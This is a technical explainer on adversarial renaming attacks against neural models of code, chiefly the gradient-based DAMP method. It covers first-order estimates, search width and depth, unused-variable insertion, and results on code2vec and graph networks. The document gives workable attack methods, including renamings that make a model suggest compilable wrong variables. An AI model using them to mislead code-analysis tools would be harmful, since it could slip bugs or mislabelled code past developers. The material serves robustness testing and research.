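# Using gradients to choose which names to change in a program, and to what, when attacking neural models of code

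## Renaming attacks, the models they target and levels of access

Neural models of code are neural networks that predict something about source code, such as a suitable name for a function or whether a line contains a bug. They learn from large collections of human-written programs. Programmers mostly pick names that describe what things do, so the models come to depend on those names. A renaming attack exploits that dependence by changing one or more identifiers (names chosen by the programmer, such as those of variables, parameters, fields or functions) in a way that changes the model's prediction without changing what the program does.

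*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) demonstrates a renaming attack on code2vec, a model that suggests names for methods. The example is a Java method that sorts an array of integers by swapping neighbours that are out of order, which the model labels "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When Yefet and colleagues renamed the parameter `array` to `ttypes` throughout and changed nothing else, the prediction became "contains", with a probability of 99.97%. This was a targeted attack because they chose "contains" before looking for a name, and only that output would count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Renaming the same parameter to `mstyleids` changed the prediction to "get" (99.99%), and renaming it to `possiblematches` changed it to "indexOf" (86.99%). A person can partly see why `possiblematches` would suggest a search,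 but the connection between `ttypes` and "contains" is much harder to see.

### Sites, replacements and the size of the search

A Java compiler uses a local variable's name only to connect each use of the variable to its declaration. If the attacker replaces every occurrence with a new name that does not clash with a reserved word or another name in scope, the program behaves as before. Renaming fields and public functions takes more care, because code in other files may refer to them.

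To fool an image classifier, an attacker can add an amount too small to notice to the intensity of each pixel. Names can't be changed this gradually, because there is no identifier one per cent of the way from `array` to `ttypes`, and anyone reading the code can see every change. Yefet and colleagues therefore defined a small change as changing one variable per program.

The attacker must decide which site to change and which replacement to put there. A site is a place in the program that the attack may alter. All occurrences of one variable count as one site, since they have to change together. In the sorting method, `array` appears nine times but is one site. The method's other four sites are `swapped`, `i`, `j` and `temp`.

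Even a program with only five sites to rename has many possible variants, because each site can take any name in the vocabulary. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) reported millions of distinct names and other values in the training data for *code2vec*. Assuming a vocabulary of one million names, renaming one variable gives 5 × 1,000,000 = 5 million candidate programs. Renaming exactly two gives 10 pairs of sites times $10^{12}$ pairs of names, or $10^{13}$ candidates, and renaming all five gives $10^{30}$. In general, renaming $m$ of $k$ sites with a vocabulary of $V$ names gives $\binom{k}{m}V^m$ candidates (slightly fewer in practice, because two variables cannot share a name).

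Alon and colleagues reported a speed of about 1,000 predictions a second in 2018. At that speed, trying all 5 million candidates for one name in one program takes about 83 minutes, which is tedious but feasible. Brute force is already awkward for a robustness test on a thousand such programs, which would take about 58 days. It is hopeless if the attacker may change two names at a time, because the $10^{13}$ candidates would take about 317 years.

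### Embeddings, loss and two uses of the gradient

A model of code works on tokens, which may be whole names, keywords and operators, or pieces of names. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has an embedding, a learned vector of perhaps 100 to 500 numbers, stored as a row of a table $E$. Software ordinarily fetches row $i$ by its index. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, gives the same result. An attacker needs the multiplication, as Yefet and colleagues point out, because the derivative with respect to an index is zero almost everywhere. The model's output varies smoothly with the entries of the one-hot vector, which has one for every possible name.

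The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For code2vec it is $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label $y$. In the sorting example, the loss is about 0.015 before the renaming. Afterwards, "sort" has a probability of at most about 0.03%, so the loss is roughly 8 or more.

A gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each number in some set changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$. The program $x$ and its label stay fixed, and the weights move a small step (of size $\eta$) in the direction that lowers the loss $J$:

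$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y)$$

An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$. An untargeted attack seeks a change to the input that raises the loss on the correct label, while a targeted attack seeks one that lowers the loss on the label the attacker wants. DAMP, the method behind the `ttypes` example, uses this gradient to choose replacement names. But a gradient describes small changes, and a renaming is a large one because it replaces one one-hot vector with another. The gradient therefore gives only an estimate of a replacement's effect, which the attacker can check by running the model on the renamed program.

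### How the models represent a program

code2vec starts from the abstract syntax tree, the tree into which a parser arranges a program, with names and constants at the leaves. For pairs of leaves it records the two values and the path through the tree between them. The statement `x = 7` gives the value `x`, a path up to an assignment node and down to an integer, and the value 7. The model looks up an embedding for each of the three parts, joins them into one vector and passes the result through a layer of weights. It then averages the vectors for the whole method, using learned attention weights that let some paths count for more than others, and compares the average with an embedding for each method name it knows. Its units are whole names, so `newArray` and `oldArray` have separate entries with nothing in common at the outset. A variable that stands at nine leaves enters every record that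 touches one of them, which is why a single renaming can disturb so much of the input.

The 2018 experiments already suggested that the model relied on identifiers. When Alon and colleagues hid the leaf values from the trained model, its F1 score (a measure of overlap between predicted and true names) fell from 58.4 to 12.3. When they hid the paths and kept the values, it fell only to 40.6. The first drop probably overstates the model's reliance on identifiers, because the hidden values also included keywords and the model had never trained on programs without those values. Still, Alon and colleagues listed dependence on variable names among the model's limitations and attributed it to training on popular projects, where the naming is usually good.

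Gated graph networks use more of a program's structure. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) makes each node and token of the syntax tree a node in a graph. It adds edges for the order of tokens, for the places where a variable was last read or written, and for the variables from which an assignment computes its value. Each node starts with a vector built from its type and the average of the embeddings of its name's subtokens (`classTypes` splits into `class` and `types`). In each of eight rounds, every node sends a message along its edges, adds up the messages it receives and updates its vector, so a changed name can affect the vectors of nodes several edges away. The two graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked instead process names character by character, so an attacker can replace a name with any string of characters. One of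 the two is a later variant from Brockschmidt's *GNN-FiLM* (2019), in which each message depends on the receiving node as well as the sender.

Seq2seq models come from machine translation and treat the program as a sequence of tokens. An encoder turns the tokens into vectors, and a decoder produces the output one token at a time, reweighting those vectors at each step. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) keeps the decoder but replaces the token sequence with syntax-tree paths, which it encodes node by node. It splits the names at the ends of each path into subtokens and sums their embeddings. On the paper's largest Java dataset, code2seq reached an F1 of 59.2 for method names, against 55.2 for the best seq2seq baseline and 42.7 for code2vec. However, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) compared seq2seq and code2seq under gradient-based attack and found code2seq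 just as vulnerable. Its explanation is that one transformation can alter several tree paths at once.

Transformers also take a sequence of tokens, but each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one for code, which is to pre-train it on a large general corpus with a task such as filling in masked tokens, then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. CodeBERT is built this way, and GraphCodeBERT's pre-training also includes predicting edges between code elements. A different design, GREAT, puts relations from a program graph directly into the transformer's weighting of tokens. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) uses GREAT to test graphs that its method extracts from pre-trained transformers. Transformers for code generally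 split names into subwords, so one identifier may occupy several tokens, in which case swapping a single token is not the same as renaming the variable.

Coding assistants in 2026 are far larger than any of these models. Yefet and colleagues counted about 350 million trainable parameters in code2vec and about 1.6 million in their gated graph network.

### The tasks

In method-name prediction, the model receives the body of a method and predicts its name. Some papers, including *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant et al., 2021), call this task code summarization or program summarization, which can mislead readers who expect the output to be an English sentence.

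Allamanis and colleagues introduced the VarMisuse task, in which a model is given a program with one use of a variable blanked out and must choose the right variable from those in scope that would compile there. Their best model chose correctly 85.5% of the time. A successful attack makes the model recommend a bug that the compiler will accept.

Defect detection models usually classify a piece of code as defective or not. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) tests one form of this task, vulnerability prediction, along with clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and authorship attribution. In code search, the model ranks programs against a query, and an attacker would want to move a program up the ranking. Yefet and colleagues suggested that a developer could draw users to a library this way, but they did not try it.

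Results from different tasks are hard to compare because the number of possible answers varies widely. code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so an untargeted attack has nearly that many ways to succeed, while a targeted attack has one. In the VarMisuse data that Yefet and colleagues used, there were two to five candidates. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

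### Levels of access

How an attacker can choose names depends on what the attacker can see of the model. The levels below are ordered only roughly from most access to least, because an attacker may know the training data well but be unable to query the model, or be able to query the model but know little about the data.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Compute gradients for any program |
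| The embedding table only | Compare names by their vectors, without knowing what the rest of the network does with them |
| Statistics of the training data | Count which names are common, or common under a particular label |
| Output scores | Try a replacement and see whether the right label lost probability |
| Output labels | Try a replacement and see only whether the answer changed |
| No access | Prepare the attack elsewhere, usually on a surrogate model, and submit it blind |

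The first level is white-box access. Attacks that rely on output scores or labels are black-box. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data and any defences as well as the model. They think such attacks serve mainly to test robustness under extreme conditions and to check whether defences work. They consider label-only attacks more practical than score-based ones because they need less information, but their classification lists only one label-only paper, compared with thirteen that use scores and three that are white-box.

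The labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not always match what an attack needs. Yefet and colleagues call their approach white-box even if the attacker has only "a similar model" to the one under attack. Chen and colleagues classify STRATA, an attack by Springer and colleagues, as black-box. STRATA uses no gradients, but one of its strategies chooses the tokens with the longest embedding vectors as replacements, which requires the embedding table, a part of the model's weights. Another strategy uses only token frequency and needs nothing from inside the model. Checking what an attack takes as input is therefore safer than relying on its label. People testing their own model already have the weights, so they can run a white-box attack whether or not an outsider could.

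### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. The robustness percentage is the share it leaves unchanged, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Yefet and colleagues report one untargeted result both ways, as 94% success and 6% robustness. Their figures cover only programs that the model originally predicted correctly and that had a variable to rename.

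In targeted tests, Yefet and colleagues count the model as robust whenever it fails to give the attacker's chosen label, even if its answer is now wrong in some other way. So when targeted robustness is 80%, far fewer than 80% of the answers may still be right.

Studies also differ in how they count successful attacks. Method names in the code2seq data average about three subtokens. If an attack changes one subtoken of a three-subtoken prediction, it counts as a complete success in a study that scores whole programs, but as one third of a success in a study that scores output tokens.

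Other papers report the F1 score under attack, which gives partial credit for partly correct names. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted subtokens that are right) with recall (the share of true subtokens that the model found). If the true name is `countLines` and the model predicts `count`, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. An attack that changed every prediction of `countLines` to `count` would lower F1 by a third, but its success rate would be 100% if success were measured on whole names.

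## Choosing a replacement name from the gradient

Once the attacker has chosen a variable to rename, such as `array` in the sorting method, they can use the gradient to give each possible new name an approximate score. This takes one forward pass through the model to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient, rather than a separate run for every name.

### The first-order estimate

Let $e(s)$ be the embedding of the current name $s$ and $e(t)$ the embedding of a candidate $t$. If the variable enters the model's input at $n$ places, each place holds its own copy of $e(s)$. The backward pass produces a gradient vector $g_i$ for each copy, which lists how fast the loss rises as each number in that copy increases. Replacing copy $i$ alone would change the loss by about $(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g_i$, where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.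 A renaming makes the same replacement at every place, so the attacker adds up the effects:

$$J(t)-J(s)\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g_i\;=\;(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g,\qquad g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i$$

This is the first-order estimate. It needs one vector $g$ for the variable, whatever the number of candidates.

In code2vec, the places are the ends of the paths that the model takes from the syntax tree. `array` appears at nine leaves, but each leaf can begin or end many paths, so the sum for $g$ may have far more than nine terms. A path from one use of `array` to another adds two terms. The attack code that Yefet and colleagues released limits the input to 200 paths per method.

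Yefet and colleagues compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector $x$ instead of the embedding. The two gradients carry the same information about names. Since $e = E^\top x$, where $E$ is the embedding table, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J = E\,g$$

This vector's entry for name $t$ is $e(t)\cdot g$. Subtracting the entry for the current name $s$ gives $(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g$, which is the first-order estimate again. Since $e(s)\cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, the attacker can leave it out without changing the ranking.

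Scoring the whole vocabulary therefore takes one dot product per name, as *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) points out for a similar attack on language models. The released code2vec configuration has 1,301,136 tokens, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, so scoring them all takes about 167 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. The configuration also limits the attack to 100,000 names, which reduces the number of multiplications to 12.8 million.

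### HotFlip, the same estimate for text

The estimate comes from work on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a network that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. To replace character $a$ with character $b$ at some position, they estimated the change in loss as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

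where $x$ is the one-hot vector at that position. In one of their examples, turning "mood" into "mooP" moved an article about Soweto from "World", with a probability of 57%, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When they allowed changes to at most 10% of an article's characters, the attack produced wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 for more than 90% of the articles.

HotFlip worked much less well on whole words, because a new word can change what a sentence means. A film review in which "good" becomes "bad" should get a different label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore replaced a word only with one that had a similar embedding (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and they didn't change common function words. Under these rules they could make only 41 adversarial reviews with one or two changed words, or 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

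Local variables don't have this problem, so an attacker who only needs to preserve the program's behavior can choose almost any name in the vocabulary. But the attacker must change every occurrence of the variable at once, so the estimate for a renaming uses the gradient summed over those occurrences. Ebrahimi and colleagues already used a similar sum in HotFlip. Inserting a character shifts every later character in the word by one position, so they add up the estimates for all the shifted positions.

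*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to language models to find the token substitutions that would most reduce what a student model learns from another model's traces.

### DAMP's update rules

DAMP, short for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs, adapts the gradient steps of ordinary training to a variable's name. Let $\bar v$ be the one-hot vector of the current name, $c$ the program, $\theta$ the fixed weights and $\eta$ a step size. For a targeted attack with the wanted label $y_{bad}$, the update is

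$$v' = \bar v-\eta\,\nabla_{\bar v}J(\theta,c,y_{bad})$$

For an untargeted attack, where $y$ is the correct label, it is

$$v' = \bar v+\eta\,\nabla_{\bar v}J(\theta,c,y)$$

The result $v'$ is no longer a one-hot vector, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry (the argmax) as the replacement. The entries of $v'$ can be negative and need not add up to one, so Yefet and colleagues are speaking loosely when they call it a distribution over names. This doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the order of the entries.

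The two rules use different gradients. An untargeted attack needs one backward pass to score all the names, and any wrong label can gain the lost probability. A targeted attack needs a separate backward pass for each label the attacker wants to try. Yefet and colleagues present targeted attacks as an advance over HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues used only to produce errors of any kind. The mathematical change is small, since it requires only a different label in the loss and the opposite sign.

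An attacker who follows the update rules literally and takes a small step will keep the current name, because its entry starts at 1 and every other name's starts at 0. The only learning rate that Yefet and colleagues mention is 0.001, as an example for ordinary training, and a step that small would hardly ever change the name. Their introduction instead describes taking the argmax of the gradient itself. Anyone reimplementing DAMP should exclude the current name from the candidates, because the two versions then agree and the step size no longer matters.

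### A worked example

A small example shows how the choice of scoring rule affects the result. Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four names. The attack is untargeted, the summed gradient is $g=(1,-0.5)$, and the current name has the embedding $(0.2,0.1)$. For candidate `a`, the move is $(0.6,-0.1)-(0.2,0.1)=(0.4,-0.2)$, and the estimate is $0.4\times1+(-0.2)\times(-0.5)=0.5$. The other estimates are calculated the same way.

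| Name | Embedding | Move from current name | First-order estimate | Estimate ÷ distance moved | Distance from $e(s)+0.5g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current | (0.2, 0.1) | none | 0 | undefined | 0.559 |
| `a` | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.112 |
| `b` | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.8, 1.4) | 1.1 | 0.482 | 2.101 |
| `c` | (−0.5, 0.4) | (−0.7, 0.3) | −0.85 | −1.116 | 1.320 |

`b` is the best replacement according to the first-order estimate. Renaming the variable to `c` should lower the loss, which would raise the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

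CARROT, a later attack on models of code, divides the estimate by the distance moved:

$$\frac{(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g}{\lVert e(t)-e(s)\rVert}$$

This score is the predicted increase in loss per unit of distance, so it depends only on the direction of the move. CARROT's rule picks `a`. Its move is exactly 0.4 times $g$, so it has the highest possible score, 1.118, which is the length of $g$. The predicted increase for `b` is more than twice as large, but `b` is five times as far away and its move is less closely aligned with $g$.

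Ebrahimi and colleagues also divided by length when they compared character insertions and deletions with single replacements. Dividing would not have changed the ranking among single replacements, because the lengths were distances between one-hot vectors, and any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt 2$ apart. Distances between embeddings vary, which is why `a` and `b` switch order under CARROT's rule.

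A third approach is to change the embedding a little and choose the nearest real name. Adding $0.5g$ to the current embedding gives $(0.7,-0.15)$, which is closest to `a`. Yefet and colleagues object that the nearest name may not be the best choice for raising the loss. In this example, `a` does score lower than `b` on the estimated change in loss. The step can also be too small to change the name. After adding only $0.1g$, the nearest name is still the current one.

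With the same numbers, DAMP's literal update changes the name only if the step size $\eta$ is greater than about 0.91. The entries of $E\,g$ are 0.15 for the current name, 0.65 for `a`, 1.25 for `b` and −0.7 for `c`. After the update, the current name has $1+0.15\eta$ and `b` has $1.25\eta$, so `b` overtakes only if $1.1\eta>1$. With a step size of 0.5, the current name leads by 1.075 to 0.625 and the argmax still selects it.

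### Why a high estimate can be wrong

The estimate extends the slope at the current name in a straight line all the way to the candidate, although the loss surface may bend in between. The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for some of the bending:

$$J(t)-J(s)\approx\Delta\cdot g+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=e(t)-e(s)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If the attacker moves twice as far in the same direction, the first term doubles and the second quadruples.

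Suppose that in the worked example the surface bends downwards equally in all directions, with a curvature of 0.5. The correction is then $-0.25$ times the squared length of the move. For `a`, the squared length is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 0.45. For `b`, which looked better before the correction, the squared length is 5.2 and the corrected estimate is −0.2, so choosing it would make the model slightly more accurate. `a` has the higher corrected estimate whenever the curvature is above 0.24.

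Short moves can also fail, because they may raise the loss too little to change the model's answer. If the correct label starts with a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.105. Adding 0.5 to the loss lowers the probability to about 55%, so the label is still the model's answer. Adding 1.1 would lower it to about 30%, and another label could then overtake it. CARROT's score ignores the size of the move, so the attacker can't use it to judge whether a name will raise the loss enough.

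code2vec has several sources of curvature. Its layer of weights ends in a function (tanh) that flattens out for large inputs, so a longer move may add nothing. Its attention weights also change with the names, and a path that had little influence before the renaming may dominate afterwards. The summed gradient treats each copy of the name as if the others stayed put, although all of them change together.

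An untargeted estimate also predicts the size of the new loss poorly. The gradient of the loss $-\log q(y)$ contains the factor $1-q(y)$, which is only 0.0146 when the model gives "sort" a probability of 98.54%. This factor shrinks all the estimates equally, so it doesn't change their ranking, but the loss can rise far more than estimated once the model becomes less confident. The gradient for a targeted attack doesn't contain this factor, so a confident prediction doesn't shrink it in the same way.

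Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, attacked text retrievers, which are models that fetch relevant passages for a query. They compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the true ranking from running the model. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. These percentages may not carry over to code2vec, because retrievers are a different kind of model and replacing a token in a passage differs from renaming a variable. Still, they suggest using the gradient to draw up a shortlist.

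A model's builder can also deliberately distort its gradients to mislead an attack. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) tests HotFlip on sentiment classifiers manipulated in this way. On the original classifier, HotFlip changed the prediction for 31.7% of the texts by replacing one token. On one of the manipulated classifiers, a similar share (31.4%) needed two replacements. On another, HotFlip first replaced function words that barely affected the prediction. A weak result from a gradient attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness until the tester has also tried an attack that doesn't use gradients.

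### Testing the shortlist

The estimate can be wrong, so DAMP runs the model on the best few candidates rather than only the first. If none of them works, it computes new gradients from the renamed programs and tries again. Yefet and colleagues describe this as a breadth-first search whose width is the number of candidates taken from each gradient and whose depth is the number of rounds. On code2vec, they set both to 2.

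For one variable, the search goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original program and compute the gradient (one forward pass and one backward pass).
2. Score every name, rename the variable to each of the two best in turn and run the model on both programs (two forward passes). Stop if either gives the wanted output.
3. Otherwise compute a gradient for each of the two renamed programs (two backward passes).
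4. Take the two best names from each of these gradients and run the model on the four resulting programs (four forward passes). If none works, the attack has failed.

The search tests six names and uses at most seven forward passes and three backward passes. With width $w$ and depth $d$, the maximum is $1+w+\dots+w^d$ forward passes and $1+w+\dots+w^{d-1}$ backward passes. These counts assume the software keeps the intermediate results of each forward pass for the backward pass that follows. If it doesn't, the search needs two more forward passes on code2vec. Testing all 100,000 names in the released configuration would take 100,000 forward passes per variable, or 100 seconds at 1,000 predictions a second.

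With a width of 2, DAMP would resolve the scoring rules' disagreement in the worked example by running the model on both `b` and `a` to see which does more damage. The second round starts from the program produced by the first and computes new gradients there. It replaces the first new name, so the finished program still differs from the original by one variable name. HotFlip's search, by contrast, accumulates changes at different positions and adds up their estimated scores. A later web summary of DAMP by Yefet and colleagues mentions two to four renamed variables, but that doesn't match the experiments in the paper.

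DAMP tries only two candidates per gradient, far fewer than some other attacks. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* re-tests the best 50 tokens at each position because the approximation "may be loose". Su and colleagues test 150 candidates at each step, and when none of them improves on the current text, they move on to the next tier of the ranking. Yefet and colleagues acknowledge that a wider or deeper search would make DAMP more successful but take longer. They report that the whole search takes a few seconds at most, so a tester would have time for a larger one. Their robustness figures are best read as upper limits, because a more thorough search from the same starting point would probably change more predictions.

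The search also starts from scratch for every program. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this among HotFlip's main drawbacks, and DAMP shares it. Even if the same odd name pushed a hundred methods towards the prediction "contains", the attack would not use that result on the next method.

### Results on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on a trained code2vec model from its creators. The data came from Java-large, which contains more than 16 million methods from 9,500 popular GitHub projects, split into 9,000 for training, 200 for validation and 300 for testing. From the test projects, they kept only methods that the model labelled correctly and that had a local variable or parameter to rename.

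They compared DAMP with three ways of choosing names without gradients and gave each the same number of trials:

- RandomVar draws names at random from the training vocabulary.
- TFIDF chooses the name $v$ with the highest value of $\#(y_{bad},v)/\#(v)$, the share of the name's occurrences in the training data that fall under the wanted label. Further trials use the next names on the list.
- CopyTarget uses the wanted label itself as the variable name, followed by the names with the nearest embeddings.

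In the untargeted test, DAMP left 6.00% of the correct predictions unchanged, compared with 34.10% for random names and 53.53% for TFIDF. The gradient clearly helps, but even a handful of random names, chosen without any information about the model, changed about two thirds of the correct predictions. code2vec was so fragile that an untargeted attack on it doesn't separate good methods from poor ones as well as a harder test would. TFIDF's result is hard to interpret because its formula requires a target label, which an untargeted attack doesn't have.

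DAMP also uses backward passes, so giving both attacks the same number of trials doesn't give them the same amount of computation. A rough calculation gives a minimum for how many more names the random attack would need to try to match DAMP. If random names fail on a given program with probability $f$, then $r$ times as many independent draws all fail with probability $f^r$. The average of $f^r$ over all programs is at least the $r$-th power of the average of $f$. Reducing the failure rate from 34.10% to 6.00% therefore requires $r$ to be at least 2.6, and it could be much larger if nearly every name fails on some programs. With twice as many random names, the attack would still fail on at least 11.6% of the predictions.

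For the targeted test, Yefet and colleagues randomly chose ten labels that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. The table gives the robustness percentage for each label. The last two columns are for a variant in which the attacker inserts an unused variable.

| Wanted label | CopyTarget, renaming | TFIDF, renaming | DAMP, renaming | TFIDF, unused variable | DAMP, unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
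| `init` | 84.47 | 74.33 | 48.44 | 96.67 | 87.62 |
| `mergeFrom` | 72.79 | 9.01 | 10.39 | 29.34 | 22.65 |
| `size` | 99.47 | 77.91 | 78.27 | 98.98 | 95.96 |
| `isEmpty` | 88.61 | 98.11 | 79.04 | 99.72 | 87.63 |
| `clear` | 89.56 | 89.00 | 82.80 | 98.55 | 97.89 |
| `remove` | 84.94 | 84.83 | 63.15 | 99.24 | 80.02 |
| `value` | 99.77 | 71.81 | 76.75 | 98.16 | 98.33 |
| `load` | 86.75 | 85.46 | 55.65 | 97.22 | 86.65 |
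| `add` | 92.88 | 86.72 | 68.60 | 95.29 | 93.75 |
| `run` | 95.11 | 40.92 | 51.52 | 62.87 | 77.63 |

The paper's highest success rate for targeted attacks, 89%, is for the label `mergeFrom`. DAMP's success rate for the second easiest label, `init`, was about 52%. On average over the ten labels, DAMP succeeded on 38.5% of the programs, TFIDF on 28.2% and CopyTarget on 10.6%. All ten labels are common, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to make the model predict a rare one.

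TFIDF beat DAMP on four of the ten labels: `mergeFrom`, `size`, `value` and `run`. Yefet and colleagues describe these differences as usually small, which is fair for the first three, where the gap was at most five percentage points, but for `run` it was more than ten. TFIDF needs only counts from the training data and makes the same suggestions for every program. When a label goes with a few distinctive variable names, those names may be enough for the attack. This probably explains the result for `mergeFrom`, because code generators produce many methods of that name with the same stock variables.

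Only about 2% of TFIDF's attacks succeeded for `isEmpty`, compared with 21% of DAMP's. One weakness of TFIDF's formula is that it gives the highest possible score to a name that occurs only once in the training data, in a method with the wanted label, although the model may have learned very little about the name from a single example. The gradient, by contrast, depends on how the model uses the name's embedding in the program under attack. Since the two methods have different strengths, a tester who has both the weights and the training data could add TFIDF's best names to DAMP's shortlist, which would require only a few more forward passes.

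A frequency count might also have suggested some of the names DAMP found. In a method that checks whether a collection contains an object, renaming `elem` to `upperhexdigits` changed the prediction from "contains" to "escape", with a probability of 99.97%. Code that escapes special characters often needs a list of hexadecimal digits, so the model may well have learned to connect the two. Renaming the same variable to `musicservice` produced "load" (93.92%), which is harder to explain.

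### Inserting an unused variable

An attacker who doesn't want to change the existing names can declare a new variable that the program never uses. DAMP first gives it a random name, then searches for a better one as before. Adding `int upperhexdigits;` to the end of the sorting method changed the prediction from "sort" to "escape", with a reported probability of 100%.

This variant was weaker than renaming. In the untargeted test, 21.83% of the predictions stayed the same (another table in the same paper gives 22.83%), compared with 54.90% for random names and 84.00% for TFIDF. In the targeted tests, DAMP's average success rate fell from 38.5% to 17.2%. It still beat TFIDF on eight of the ten labels, losing narrowly on `value` and by almost 15 points on `run`. Yefet and colleagues suggest that an unused variable affects too small a part of the code. The first-order estimate is consistent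 with this, because a new variable appears at only one leaf, so fewer paths contribute to its summed gradient than for a variable that the method uses throughout.

A few unused variables worked as attacks on more than one program. Adding the declaration `int introsorter = 0;` changed the predictions for two unrelated methods, one of them correctly labelled "indexOf", to "sort" with 100% probability. Yefet and colleagues found that such cases were rare and most adversarial names did not work on other programs.

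They argue that removing unused code before it reaches the model would not be a complete defence, because no algorithm can detect all unreachable code. That is true in general, but their experiments inserted a plain declaration of a variable that nothing reads, which ordinary development tools detect easily. The unused-variable results are therefore weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a system that removes unused code first. Such a system would leave a renamed variable unchanged if the program needs it.

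## Applying the method to graph networks and transformers

code2vec has one embedding for each whole name, so an attacker can rank every possible replacement with a single list of scores. Graph networks and transformers usually build their representation of a name from smaller pieces, either characters or subwords. For these models the attacker has to score the pieces and then put a name together from them.

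Suppose a name consists of $m$ pieces, $t_1$ to $t_m$, and occurs $n$ times in the program. Let $g_{k,j}$ be the gradient for piece $k$ of occurrence $j$. The first-order estimate for replacing the pieces with $t'_1$ to $t'_m$ at every occurrence is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(e(t'_k)-e(t_k)\big)\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{n}g_{k,j}$$

Each piece has its own term in the estimate, so the attacker can choose the best replacement for each one separately. There are about 8 billion strings of seven lower-case letters, but finding the one with the highest estimate takes only 7 × 26 = 182 scores. The estimate assumes that the effects of the pieces add up, but the model may respond to a combination of pieces quite differently from how it responds to each piece alone.

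### Characters in graph networks

Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph networks, GGNN (a gated graph neural network) and GNN-FiLM. Both compute a vector for each name by running a convolution over its characters. DAMP therefore differentiates the loss with respect to each character's one-hot vector, and the names it produces look like random typing. In one program `destination` became `scsqbhj`, and in another `requestedTypes` became `chzuzb`.

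Both new names are shorter than the originals, but swapping characters one for one can't change a name's length, and the paper doesn't explain how DAMP sets it. Networks of this kind often pad short names with a blank symbol up to a fixed length, so the attack could treat the blank as another character. Anyone reimplementing the attack also has to reject strings that aren't valid C# names, such as reserved words and strings that start with a digit.

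The task was VarMisuse on C# programs. In the program containing `destination`, the blank was in the method `Equals`, and GGNN correctly chose the field `DestinationType`. DAMP renamed `destination`, which belongs to a different method, and the model then chose `SourceType`. The two fields have the same type, so the program still compiles with the wrong one.

A renaming can have an effect at this distance because Yefet and colleagues' GGNN has six layers of message passing and their GNN-FiLM has ten. In a six-layer network, a name can't affect the answer if it is more than six edges from every node the model uses to make its choice. The gradient for such a name is exactly zero, so the attacker can rule it out without trying any replacements.

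The resulting bugs vary in seriousness, but each counts as one success for the attack. After the attack renamed `requestedTypes` to `chzuzb`, the model filled a blank in a constructor with `RequestedTypes` where `RuntimeTypes` belonged. The constructor would then overwrite one property and never set the other. In another program, the wrong choice would only put the wrong name into an error message.

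The data contained about 220,000 examples from 29 popular C# projects. Yefet and colleagues used the test examples that each model had answered correctly. DAMP never renamed the correct variable or the one that the attack was meant to make the model choose. This restriction makes the attack harder, because renaming either variable would directly change one of the model's options. For comparison, the CharBruteForce attack replaced every character of the name at random and had the same number of trials as DAMP.

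On both networks DAMP took only the single best name from each gradient, with up to three rounds on GGNN and ten on GNN-FiLM.

| Model | Attack | Most names tried | Robustness to random characters | Robustness to DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | Untargeted | 3 | 96.24% | 57.99% |
| GGNN | Targeted | 3 | 97.84% | 69.00% |
| GNN-FiLM | Untargeted | 10 | 95.56% | 83.55% |
| GNN-FiLM | Targeted | 10 | 96.19% | 87.62% |

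(The paper's text gives 98.84% for the random targeted attack on GGNN, but its table has 97.84%.)

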